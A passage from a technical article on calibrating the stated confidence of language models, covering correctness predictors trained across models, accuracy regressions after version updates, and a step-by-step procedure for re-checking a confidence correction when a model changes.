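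When a model is updated, a user could in principle use the old version, with its fitted correction, as the reference for the new one. Kong and colleagues did not test this, and the old correction would first have to be reliable in each regime. The method also becomes impractical for open-ended questions, because the amount of computation grows with the number of different answers. A small labelled sample, usually of fewer than 200 questions, still helps the user choose the reference.

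### Predictors trained on many models

A correction map depends on the model because its only input is the stated confidence, which each model uses differently. A predictor that reads the question and the answer avoids this problem. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen3 8B to judge the answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using about 10,000 graded answers from each model to MMLU exam questions. The predictor reads the question, the model's name and the full answer, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked if the answer is right.

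They then tested the predictor on two models it had not been trained on and, separately, on a new set of questions. The table compares its results with those of predictors trained on the model or questions being tested.

| New to the predictor | ECE, general predictor | ECE, trained for the case | AUROC, general predictor | AUROC, trained for the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (model) | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.853 |
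| Qwen3 32B (model) | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.896 | 0.895 |

The predictor worked about as well on the new models as one trained for them. On new questions it still ranked answers well, but its confidence was off by about 10 points. Fitting a correction map on 5% of the TriviaQA answers, or roughly 700, lowered the ECE to 0.031. A correction that only resets a constant should need far fewer.

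A single predictor can serve several models partly because a model seems to have little special knowledge of its own errors. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly. Neither had a clear advantage in predicting its own correctness. When the predictors could also read the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. In a version of the general predictor that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.3%.

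This approach suits a company that runs many models more than a user with 50 labelled questions, since it took about 80,000 graded answers. Another version needs no training. The user puts the five most similar graded questions into the prompt of a model that judges the answer. With Qwen3 32B judging the answers of Gemma 3 27B, this lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.119. It made little difference with the smaller Qwen3 8B. Both versions are likely to do worse on hard questions, where the predictor can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

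### What an update can break

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average without improving on every kind of question. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates within families of open models, such as Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but each update also turned some right answers into wrong ones. On a set of short programming exercises, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these.

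The new model's confidence, measured by token probabilities, is not a reliable way to find these new errors, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu tested it on hard exam questions. It identified the new errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had answered correctly, but a user without labels does not know which questions those are. Across all the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, presumably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

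Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or three problems, on a set of 164 programming problems. The new model therefore still needs testing even if the old one is kept as a backup.

The best prompt can also change from one model to another. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a new way of asking for confidence when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source. The new prompt improved calibration for nearly all the models but lowered the accuracy of their judgements, mainly in older models. A user who rejected such a prompt for an old model could reconsider it for a new one, but would then have to fit a new correction.

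### Re-testing after a change

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of questions and running it again whenever the provider, the model version, the numerical precision or the sampling settings change. If the results become clearly worse, the user should pause or return to the old version. For corrected confidence, the check could go as follows:

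1. Fix the model version where the provider allows it, and save the prompt, the settings, the questions, the reference answers and the old model's answers.
2. Before switching, give the new version about 50 questions from each regime and 50 ordinary ones, with the old prompt. Check that the replies still contain a usable confidence.
3. Grade the answers that differ from the old ones. The others keep their old grades.
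4. In each regime, compare the new accuracy with the average confidence after the old correction.
5. Keep the correction if the gap is below about 1.4 standard errors. Otherwise, estimate ρ again from the new answers.
6. Certify any deferral threshold again, on questions that played no part in the new fit.

The third step saves work when people grade the answers by hand. It also shows the most that accuracy can have changed, because an unchanged answer is as right or wrong as before. If the new version repeats 45 of the old model's 50 answers, its accuracy on the 50 questions can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Its stated confidence can still change on all 50, so the new confidence figures are needed even where the answers are the same.

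Suppose the new version states 90% confidence on the 50 regime questions and gets 38 right, or 76%. The old discount gives 54%, 22 points too low. The standard error is 6 points, so a gap of more than 8 or 9 points calls for a new estimate. The new ρ is 1 − 0.76/0.90 = 0.16.

The new estimate should not include the old model's answers. If the user combined 200 answers from the old model, which were 54% accurate, with the 50 from the new model, the combined accuracy would be 58%, and the corrected confidence would still be 18 points too low. The questions also have to be a fair sample of the regime. If the user collected them because the old model got them wrong, almost any other model will do better on them, even one that is no better in the regime as a whole.

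A provider can also change how it runs a model without changing the model's name, for example by using lower numerical precision. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* therefore suggests repeating the check on a schedule, such as quarterly. Some of the questions should be new each time, because an update can create kinds of failure that the old questions do not cover.
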